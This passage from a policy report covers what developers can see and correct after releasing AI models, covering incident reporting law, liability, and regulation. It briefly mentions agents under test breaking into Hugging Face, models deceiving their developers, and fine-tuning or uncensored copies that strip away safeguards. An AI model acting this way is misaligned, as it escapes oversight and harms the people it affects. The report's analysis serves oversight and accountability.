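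| Hosted access, no data retention | Each request, only while the model is answering it | Yes, but this may break the product |
| A cloud company or contractor runs the model | Whatever the contract sends back, which may be nothing | Often only by supplying a new model |
| Open weights | Public posts and voluntary reports | No |

OpenAI could reverse its GPT-4o update within days because ChatGPT is its own app. But even a full record of conversations leaves out what people do afterwards. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had disrupted an account linked to Iran that was using Claude to compile "targeting handbooks" on US naval forces from public information. According to IANS's *Iran‑linked operators used Claude AI to target US naval bases* (2026), Anthropic could describe the account's software for tracking ships, its list of personnel named in photo captions, and its research into weaknesses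 in shipboard equipment. It could not tell whether Iran had used any of this in a military operation.

Some business customers have contracts under which the provider keeps no requests or answers. An automatic filter can still check each request as it passes through. But if someone discovers in May that the model has been leaving allergies out of a hospital's patient notes, the provider can't go back to April's notes to see how often it happened. This is a drawback for the hospital, but the contract also protects its patients if someone breaks into the provider's servers.

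Developers that do keep conversations may still not want their staff to read them. Privacy-preserving usage analysis is a compromise, and Anthropic described one such system, Clio, in 2024. In outline, it works like this:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details.
2. Software groups similar summaries together.
3. A language model writes a short description of each group.
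4. The software hides any group that is too small, since a description of a few people might identify them.
5. Staff see only the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group.

This works well for discovering new uses. If doctors began using a general chatbot for consultations with an interpreter, a group with that description could appear, and the developer would learn about a use it had never tested. It works less well for rare faults. Suppose a fault appears in one of every 100,000 conversations and the software hides groups of fewer than 50. A sample of a million conversations would contain the fault about ten times, so staff would never see it as a separate group. A summary such as "user asks for a clinical note" would not reveal the missing allergy either, because finding it requires comparing the note with the consultation.

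Vadlamani and colleagues compare how much of a model different kinds of auditor can see. A company's own teams can usually inspect everything inside the model, while outside auditors and regulators get partial access. Independent researchers and ordinary users see only its inputs and outputs, yet they often encounter failures that controlled tests miss. The paper concludes that none of these groups has a complete view.

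### The strike on a school in Minab

The most serious known case of a developer losing track of how its model is used involves the US military. Scientific American reports that in late 2024, Anthropic made Claude available on a platform run by the software company Palantir and cleared for information up to "secret". Palantir also makes the Maven Smart System, which US Central Command uses to choose targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Maven uses Claude and other AI tools to suggest and rank targets and help match weapons to them.

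On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, at least 120 of them children. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the attack: "we don't know exactly how these models were used."

Court records support the claim that Anthropic could not have known. Anthropic had sued the government after the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk and banned its products. In April, Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported a filing in which the company said it had no view of its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and no "kill switch". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in August, treats the main facts as undisputed:

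- Anthropic cannot see the prompts that the Pentagon sends to Claude.
- It cannot access, alter or shut down a model after deployment.
- The version for national security users records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and this monitor cannot intervene.
- Anthropic's ban on certain uses is only a term in a contract, which it has no technical means of enforcing.

The commercial version of Claude, by contrast, has safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes step in.

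The order went in Anthropic's favour, but the wider dispute continues. A US appeals court ruled for the government in September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The judges split two to one, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Constantin's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

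What went wrong before the strike is less certain, because the Pentagon had not published its review by late September. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises what officials told Bloomberg about the review. They cited bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much trust in Maven. US databases still listed the site as a military base, although walls had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017. Maven received the site along with other candidates and recommended it as a target for the first day. It isn't clear why some users had expected the system to flag out-of-date records.

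Palantir told Bloomberg that there is no evidence of a fault in its software, and that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in intelligence. A person familiar with the work said that Palantir has since added features that re-check the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Adding such a check after the disaster suggests that it was technically possible, but doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

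None of this establishes that Claude helped select the school. If it did, its logs might show only that it handled a false record correctly. They might also show that Claude ignored information contradicting the record, which Anthropic would need to know to improve the model. Anthropic can't tell whether either happened.

Amodei also said that Anthropic requires a human to make the final decision, and that he thought this principle had been obeyed. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. He may have had good reason to believe it, but Anthropic had no way to check. Even if the principle was obeyed, people may not have decided carefully. The military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel, so this average is not the time spent on each target, but officials told Bloomberg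 that the pace left less time for extra checks.

Torpey's account includes a failure to share information that had nothing to do with AI. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, and the people who planned the strike never saw the notes. Since the information did not reach the people who needed it for years, even within one organisation, it would be optimistic to expect reports to travel reliably between a hospital, a medical firm and a developer.

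The Pentagon also had reasons for keeping Anthropic out. A supplier that can read military prompts could leak them, and the Pentagon warned in a memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during an operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had such access, but the general worry is reasonable. A hospital might also not want a developer to be able to switch off its assistant remotely. In both cases the customer could keep the logs itself, search them when something goes wrong, and send the developer a description of the fault without the secret details. This works only if the customer knows what to look for and is willing to report it.

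### Who must report, and how fast

Laws can require a party to report when it otherwise would not. California's SB 53 (text on CounselStack), in force since January 2026, and the EU AI Act both impose such duties.

| Rule | Who must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering the incident |
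| SB 53, imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | The national market surveillance authority | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 if someone has died; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |

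The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them.

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. The term mainly covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. If a model left allergies out of patient notes in many hospitals, that would probably not count. The EU's term, "serious incident", is broader and includes serious harm to one person's health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

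The two laws also differ in who must report. Under SB 53, only the developer must, although members of the public may. The EU AI Act also requires deployers to report. If a bank finds that its loan assistant has been illegally rejecting applicants because of their sex, it must tell the assistant's provider, who must then report to the authority. But the Act has no equally specific requirement for the provider to tell the developer of the underlying model, so the developer, who could retrain the model, may not learn of the problem.

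All these deadlines start when somebody learns of the incident. A developer that can't see how people use its model may never learn of an incident, and one that chooses not to look has fewer to report. The rules therefore help most where the developer can already see use well, as with its own app, and least with open weights.

The regulator also shares little of what it learns. California exempts incident reports from its public records law to protect trade secrets, security and similar interests. This may make companies more willing to give details, but a hospital can't look up whether others have had the same problem. Instead, the state will publish an annual summary of anonymous, combined figures. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary, so there is no official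 count yet for the law's first year.

A developer can learn about some failures after release from public incident databases. The AI Incident Database, for example, takes submissions from anyone and relies heavily on news stories. These databases can show that a kind of failure exists, and developers can search them for uses they had not thought of. But they are a poor guide to how common a failure is. One model may have five times as many reports as another only because it has five times as many users, or because journalists find it more interesting.

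### What developers have promised to do about new risks

Many leading developers have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting severe risks. In principle, a framework could say how the company will look for unexpected dangers after release, who will decide what to do, and when it will withdraw a model.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. The frameworks focused on risk categories chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

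This is a serious gap for risks that appear late, since many of them don't fit any category that anyone has chosen. Under the criteria, developers should also keep checking that their safeguards still work. A promise to test a model thoroughly before release does not cover this.

Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised. They acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop good practice. But a company that adopted the best commitment on each point from the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain the low scores.

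The scores also don't show what each company promises today, because developers revise their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that some earlier revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation. Phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" were common even for major decisions such as pausing development. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a regulator would struggle to prove a violation if the company had only said it might consider acting.

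### Changing a hosted model

Once a provider that hosts a model has confirmed a fault, it can quickly change the model's standing instructions, add a filter, or go back to an earlier version. Retraining takes much longer. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that time pressure once a model is in use rules out full retraining as a first response, so quick corrections tend to work around the fault and leave its cause in the weights.

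A provider can also withdraw a model completely. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive mentioned his researchers' discovery to White House officials and then to the treasury secretary. On Friday 12 June, the government demanded that Anthropic fix the weakness or take the model off the market within 90 minutes. It then banned foreign nationals from using the company's most powerful models. Nolan reports that Anthropic took this as an effective ban on the models themselves and withdrew them.

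Nobody could have withdrawn open weights. But the case also shows that withdrawal can harm customers. A medical firm that had built its assistant on one of these models would have lost it within days of launch because of a weakness in cybersecurity, even if the assistant wrote perfect notes.

Smaller corrections can do damage too. Suppose 50 firms each use a hosted model to produce 10,000 notes a day, and the model leaves out an allergy in one note out of 1,000. The provider releases an update that prevents nine in ten of these omissions. But the update also changes the layout of the notes slightly, and one firm's software then fails to read 2% of that firm's notes.

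| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty notes a day, all 50 firms | 500 | 250 |
| Faulty notes a day, the unlucky firm | 10 | 201 |

The provider sees the total number of faulty notes fall by half, but one firm has 20 times as many as before. An unreadable note is probably less dangerous than one that omits an allergy, because staff will notice that it is unreadable, but the firm will still want the old version back.

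Providers can reduce this problem by offering dated versions of a model and warning customers before retiring one. The medical firm can then test the update on its own notes before switching. However, every customer who stays on the old version also keeps the fault. Waiting several months for a layout change does no harm, but if the old version omits allergies, the provider might reasonably insist that customers switch within a few days.

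Anthropic's arrangement with the Pentagon is an extreme version of this choice. The models on the military's systems do not change after deployment. To correct one, Anthropic has to train and supply a replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before anyone may use it. This protects the military from sudden changes and from interference by its supplier, but a known fault can remain in use until the replacement has passed testing.

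### Copies that stay in circulation

After an open release, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't make them. Every existing copy continues to work. It can also take down its own download page, which stops new users from getting the faulty model there but doesn't affect copies on other accounts, other sites or private machines.

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the security company 10a Labs (2026) measured how far copies spread when people deliberately remove a model's safeguards. Between January 2024 and March 2026, it found 3,471 original models of this kind on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies of such models. If Hugging Face deleted all the originals, 70% of the total would remain. These figures count pages rather than distinct models, since several pages can offer the same weights in different formats. They also exclude copies on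 other sites and copies people have already downloaded.

The copies are more concentrated in a few accounts than the originals are. Three accounts had published 52% of them, and one of these, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. A site could therefore make such models much harder to find by acting on a few accounts. This would not affect people who already have the files, and other people could upload them again.

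An honest firm would want to install a correction but might not be able to. The medical firm would have to repeat its fine-tuning and tests on the corrected base model. Patches like the one Han and Takahashi added to whole families of derivatives could save some of this work, but they can have side effects. The firm also first has to hear that a patch exists, and if it got the model from an intermediary, the developer doesn't know whom to tell.

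The developer could help corrections reach the hospital sooner by publishing them in one fixed place, each with a description of the fault and a test that reveals it. The firm could check that place automatically, and the hospital could ask for proof that it does. If the firm has gone out of business, the hospital would have to find another supplier to retrain the model, or stop using the assistant.

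## Who is responsible for harm that appears late

Suppose a patient at the hospital has a severe reaction to penicillin because the assistant left the allergy out of a note and the doctor signed it without noticing. The developer could have changed the base model before release, but could not have known about the terse clinical notes. The hospital now knows about the fault but can't retrain the model.

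The legal scholars Fraser and Suzor argue that a party can coherently be held accountable only if it has knowledge and control at the same time (cited in Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). Often no party in an AI supply chain has both.

Reed and colleagues give three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may not know about a risk in its own system. Suppliers may keep what they know secret for commercial reasons, or they may not realise they have created a risk. The risk may also come from the way several suppliers' parts interact, so that it appears only in use. A law that requires suppliers to disclose what they know addresses the secrecy, but suppliers can't disclose a risk they haven't discovered.

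*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists four grounds for assigning a duty: control, the ability to foresee harm, benefit, and the capability to act. In the penicillin case, different grounds apply to different parties. The medical firm chose the training notes and was best placed to foresee that terse notes might teach the model to omit things. The original developer probably has the most money and expertise. The hospital decides how carefully doctors check the notes. So the grounds alone are not enough to decide who should have prevented the harm or who should pay for it.

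### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act assigns duties by role. It calls a foundation model a "general-purpose AI model" and defines a "provider" as whoever develops a model or product and puts it on the market.

| Role | In the hospital example | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Developer of the base model | Document the model, inform firms that build on it, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
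| Provider of a model with "systemic risk" | The same developer, if the model is among the most capable | Also test for and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
| Provider of a high-risk system | The company that sells the assistant | Manage risks, document the product, and make it accurate and open to human oversight | December 2027 or August 2028 |
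| Deployer of a high-risk system | The hospital | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The last two rows apply only if the assistant counts as high-risk, and a simple note-taking tool may not. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new dates. Rules for listed uses, such as assessing people's credit, apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

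*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticizes the changes as mostly cosmetic and says they have only given the EU more time. Meanwhile, a bank whose loan assistant treats women unfairly may be breaking discrimination law, but the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to the bank. The duties for general-purpose models kept their original dates, and the EU has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

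The most useful of these duties for risks that appear late is to inform firms that build on a model. The developer must tell them enough to understand the model's abilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. This includes the model's intended tasks, its permitted uses, and how to connect it to other software. The medical firm could use this information to decide what to test.

However, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk. The medical firm downloaded open weights and may never have spoken to the developer, so it could have the weakest right to information when it needs it most. The exemption makes sense for a volunteer who publishes a small model and can't support everyone who downloads it, but it also covers large companies.

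There is also no duty to send information back to the developer. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, point out that developers of models without systemic risk don't have to monitor them after release. They would keep one party mainly responsible before a product goes on sale, to avoid duplicated work, but afterwards require everyone in the chain to share the information others need to fix a problem.

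A deployer can also become a provider. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), deployers take on a provider's duties if they put their own brand on someone else's system, substantially modify it, or use it for a high-risk purpose. For example, a hospital that bought a general chatbot and began using it to decide which emergency patients to treat first could become a provider without writing any code.

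### The one-third rule

Someone who fine-tunes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new model under a separate test. The Act does not define when this happens, so the European Commission issued guidelines in 2025. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission expects such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

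Suppose the developer trained the base model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The line is then

(3 × 10²⁴) / 3 = 10²⁴

If fine-tuning the model for the hospital takes 10²⁰ operations, it falls short of the line by a factor of

10²⁴ / 10²⁰ = 10,000

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token. For a model with 30 billion weights, that is 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations per token, so 10²⁰ operations would cover about 560 million tokens. To reach the threshold, the medical firm would need about 5.6 trillion tokens, or 5.6 billion clinical notes at 1,000 tokens each.

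Yet Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on only 100 everyday examples can greatly weaken a model's safety. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, warn that any threshold based on computing power will miss changes like this, which need very little of it. A firm could also keep its changes just below the threshold. Orrick notes that the guidelines do not settle whether a firm's successive changes are counted together. If they are, four rounds of fine-tuning at 10% each would exceed the one-third threshold, even though each round is well below it.

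The rule does have advantages. A firm can often work out in advance which side of the line it is on, and thousands of small firms avoid paperwork that would probably achieve little. The Commission also treats the line only as an indication, so a modification below it could still count if it changed the model enough. But crossing the line would not necessarily make the hospital's patients safer. For a model without systemic risk, the new provider mainly has to document its own changes, and the Act would not require it to test for missing allergies just because it had crossed the line.

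For modifications below the threshold, the guidelines do not state who must keep the model's documentation accurate. Orrick reads them as leaving the duty with the original provider, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. Because the original provider may not know about the modification, Orrick advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. This is harder for developers who release open weights, because they can lose their open-source exemption if they impose too many conditions, although the Commission accepts reasonable safety restrictions.

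### When a patient sues in Europe

The patient with the penicillin reaction can seek compensation under the EU's Product Liability Directive, but not under the AI Act, which regulates companies. The EU has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must put the new version into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after that date.

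The directive makes manufacturers liable without proof that they were careless. The patient has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Software now explicitly counts as a product, whether it runs on the hospital's computers or over the network. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release.

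More than one company may be liable for the missing allergy:

- The company that sells the assistant is the manufacturer of the finished product.
- The medical firm may be liable as the maker of a defective component, the fine-tuned model.
- The developer of the base model may also be liable as a component maker, but only if its own component was defective and made the product defective.

If several parties are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them and leave them to divide it among themselves. This helps when it is hard to separate the base model's contribution to the harm from that of the clinical notes.

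Under the directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes a manufacturer too. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a hazard. This test does not depend on computing power, so the medical firm could become a manufacturer even if its fine-tune used only one ten-thousandth of the computing power needed to make the firm a model provider under the AI Act.

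The original developer can still face claims over changes within its control, including modifications it authorised. A provider that uses its own servers to fine-tune a model for a customer is therefore more exposed to such claims than one whose published weights someone else altered privately. Courts will have to decide whether a developer authorises a particular change by releasing a model under an open licence that permits changes.

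Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market. That defence would protect many developers from risks that appear late, so the directive limits it for software. The defence does not apply if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still within the manufacturer's control. A company that learns its hosted model omits allergies, and could correct it but does not, would have difficulty arguing that the model was safe when it was released.

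Another defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. This could cover some risks that appear late, but it is narrow because the test is the most advanced knowledge available to anyone, not what the developer knew. A company sued over emergent misalignment in a model from 2023 might have succeeded with this defence, but success would be much harder after Betley and colleagues published their experiments. The missing allergies were probably always discoverable, because the medical firm could have compared a few hundred draft notes with the recordings. Member states can also restrict or remove this defence for some products.

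A patient who has no access to the weights, the scaffold or the logs would struggle to prove the defect. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the claim is likely to be right. This shifts some of the burden of tracing a fault to the companies that can investigate it.

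Many losses fall outside the directive. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses caused by its AI agent, and that the new rules would not make sellers of agents pay for lost money. Someone wrongly refused a loan would also have to use other laws. Free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, so a patient harmed by a hobbyist's derivative could claim only against the company that built it into a product.

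The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made claims based on carelessness easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain. Members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

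### Foreseeable harm in American courts

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act, and claims for injury mostly depend on state law. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts usually ask whether a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger, but do not normally require it to have foreseen the exact sequence of events.

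Rane argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that basing responsibility on foreseeability discourages companies from looking for possible harm. The company that made an AI system is best able to find out how it might cause harm, but if it looks and finds something, it can no longer claim ignorance. Rane would instead judge each party by what it should have found out with proper effort. A developer could defend itself by showing that outsiders had tested the model on a representative sample of its real uses and by publishing the results. That standard suits a finished medical product better than a base model, whose future uses nobody can sample before release.

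Component makers have a further defence in many states. The supplier of a general-purpose part is usually not liable for a dangerous product that someone else builds with it, but can be if the part was defective or if the supplier took a substantial part in fitting it into the product's design.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested how this applies to language models. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old boy in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its founders and Google, where the founders had worked on language models. She argued that Google had supplied technology for the app and helped integrate it.

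In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also allowed the component claim against Google, because Garcia had alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. At that stage, the judge was deciding whether the allegations, if proved, could support a claim. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no court decided whether Google was liable.

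The case therefore shows that an upstream developer can face such a claim, but not when the claim would succeed. If participation in a product's design remains the test for liability, it may also discourage developers from helping. A developer that sends engineers to the medical firm to make the assistant safer is taking part in the design, so it could have a weaker defence than one that publishes its weights and ignores all questions.

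California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, relies on foreseeability in a different setting. It concerns the break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing itself, so no customer was involved in causing the harm. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If a court agreed that OpenAI only needed to foresee the general danger, and not how the agents would organise themselves, future claimants could try the same argument against developers whose customers cause harm, though they would still have to address the customer's role.

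Companies may also blame the person who was supposed to check the system. Rane describes how Tesla argued that a driver should have prevented a fatal crash while its Autopilot software was on. In 2025 the jury accepted part of this argument, assigning two-thirds of the fault to the driver and one-third to Tesla, although Rane says the jury did not accept it. The hospital's doctor signed a note that left out the allergy, so an American jury might well divide responsibility similarly.

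### Rules upstream, rules downstream, or neither

Courts act after somebody is hurt, while regulators can require precautions earlier. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, by Williams and colleagues, compares three ways of dealing with risky modifications. It was written with the EU and the UK in mind, and assumes that governments will regulate upstream developers in some form.

Governments could require firms that modify models to test or register the modified version. A regulator could then act against such a firm without waiting for the original developer. But these firms are numerous and varied. Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, which allows modifications, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 by late that year. The rules would burden small firms disproportionately, and some firms might ignore them, expecting no inspection. Requiring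 a firm to find hidden faults also achieves little if it lacks the access or skill to find them.

Alternatively, governments could make upstream developers prepare for what others might do to their models. They could require developers to test modified copies, leave a safety margin, check customers' identities or restrict fine-tuning. This involves far fewer companies, and some already take such measures. But a regulator might then have no power over a firm that deliberately removed the safeguards. Developers could also respond by banning useful modifications or monitoring customers more closely, which would increase developers' power and threaten customers' privacy. Many of the measures do not work for models with open weights.

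Governments could instead publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies, without adding new duties. Liability suits risks that appear late because nobody needs to predict them. It also targets only harm that has happened. However, injured people often can't find out what went wrong, case law develops slowly, and the firms most likely to cause harm may be the least likely to read guidance.

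Williams and colleagues recommend starting with guidance, making any rules for upstream developers cover modifications, and monitoring whether modified models cause enough harm to justify further measures. If the harm is great enough, they suggest imposing duties on a downstream firm only when the original model is already regulated and the firm either knowingly made a significant change to the safeguards or has other reason to believe its modification could create an unacceptable risk. The firm would then have to register and show either that the risk had not risen too far or that it had dealt with the risk.

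This proposal would cover someone who strips the safeguards from a powerful model, but probably not the medical firm, which weakened the refusals by accident and had no particular reason to suspect it. The original developer could change that by warning customers that ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, since Williams and colleagues suggest treating an explicit warning as one sign of risk. But a warning that applied to every fine-tune would bring thousands of harmless firms back under the regime.

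### Approving a modified aircraft

Aviation regulators have long dealt with companies that modify other companies' products. In the US and the EU, no aircraft can fly commercially without a type certificate, which confirms that its design meets safety rules. As Williams and colleagues explain, a company that wants to modify a certified aircraft, for example by adding winglets to save fuel, must get a supplemental type certificate. It must test how the change affects the performance and safety of the whole aircraft, rather than testing only the winglets.

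The effort depends on the change. Regulators treat a change as minor if it does not appreciably affect things like weight, balance, strength or reliability. A very extensive redesign may need a completely new certificate.

Applied to AI, this would make the medical firm responsible for showing that its fine-tuned model still works safely inside the assistant. That seems sensible, because the firm chose the change and can test the result. The original developer would also not have to predict every modification.

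Sorting changes into minor and major would be much harder for AI models than for aircraft, though. An engineer can usually estimate how a winglet will affect an aircraft's weight, but the subject of the fine-tuning data is a poor guide to how a model's refusals will change. A regulator would need a standard set of tests to decide whether a change was minor, so even harmless changes would have some testing costs.

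The number of fine-tuned models also makes it hard to approve each one. Aviation regulators require certificates for aircraft that will fly, not for every design on an engineer's computer. Governments could similarly require approval only for modified models used in hospitals and other settings where mistakes are dangerous. This would not stop the fake images of women described earlier, because their makers would never apply for approval.

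### How a rule for one firm can lower safety

Approval at the point of use puts most of the work on downstream firms. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory, the mathematics of how people respond to each other's choices, to show how such a rule could make the final product less safe. In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number:

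1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one or both firms.
2. The two firms agree how to share the revenue.
3. The upstream firm brings the model to safety level *u*, at a cost of *u*².
4. The downstream firm raises it to a final level *s*, at a cost of (*s* − *u*)².
5. The product earns revenue equal to *s*, because customers pay more for a safer product.

Suppose the firms split the revenue equally. Their profits are then

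upstream: ½*s* − *u*²

downstream: ½*s* − (*s* − *u*)²

With no rule, the downstream firm keeps adding safety until any more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue, which happens when its contribution, *s* − *u*, reaches ¼. The upstream firm expects this and faces the same trade-off, so it also contributes *u* = ¼. The product's total safety level, *s*, is then 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires only the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 0.49, slightly below what the two firms already achieve together. The upstream firm can then contribute nothing to safety. The downstream firm must reach 0.49 alone, which costs it 0.49² = 0.2401, but it still makes a small profit because its half of the revenue is 0.245. The upstream firm's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the product becomes slightly less safe.

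Without the rule, the upstream firm would have been wrong to do nothing, because the downstream firm would have added only 0.25 and the upstream firm would have earned 0.125. The rule guarantees the upstream firm a reasonably safe product that the downstream firm pays for.

The formulas in the paper give these results for different rules, with the revenue still split equally:

| Rule | Added upstream | Added downstream | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
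|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Downstream minimum of 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Minimum of 0.50 upstream and 1 downstream | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety standard for the downstream firm lowers safety only if it is set between 0.375 and 0.50. Below 0.375, the upstream firm earns more by carrying on as before. Above 0.50, the rule raises safety, though the downstream firm does most of the safety work. Laufer and colleagues prove that some harmful minimum exists for any revenue split that gives both firms a share.

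Upstream effort falls less consistently than final safety does. In the paper's worked example, the firms bargain over the revenue split after learning that the minimum safety level is 0.49, and the upstream firm gets 88%. It then adds 0.245 to safety, almost as much as without the rule, while the downstream firm's profit falls to zero. Final safety is again 0.49.

In the last row of the table, rules on both firms double the safety level and leave both better off. The firms could not reach this result with an informal promise. Once the upstream firm had raised safety to 0.50, the downstream firm would earn 0.25 by keeping its word but 0.313 by adding only 0.25 to the safety level. The upstream firm would expect this and invest less. A rule that binds both firms prevents this, which may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

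In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer cautions that the team's model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The AI Act puts duties on both developers and downstream firms. But a developer that trained an AI model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations falls below the systemic-risk line and mainly has to provide documents, while the maker of a high-risk product has to meet safety requirements. This is closer to the case that worries Laufer and colleagues, a rule for downstream firms alone. Whether it would backfire depends on whether the requirements are weaker than what the two firms would have done anyway, which nobody has measured.

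The result also depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid a tenth as much in the simple model, the harmful range would shrink to between 0.0375 and 0.05, because the upstream firm would be putting in little effort that it could withdraw. The model assumes that both firms know each other's costs and that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum. A regulator can't do either for a risk that nobody has noticed yet.

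Two other assumptions fit poorly with real models. The first is that the downstream firm can replace any safety the upstream firm leaves out, if it spends enough. A medical firm can't remove dangerous biology from the original training data once the model has been trained, so upstream neglect is more serious than it is in the equations. The second is that the downstream firm can only add safety or leave it unchanged, whereas real firms often reduce it by accident when they fine-tune. A rule that made the medical firm test its finished model could therefore catch damage that the equations leave out, even if it also encouraged the original developer to do less.
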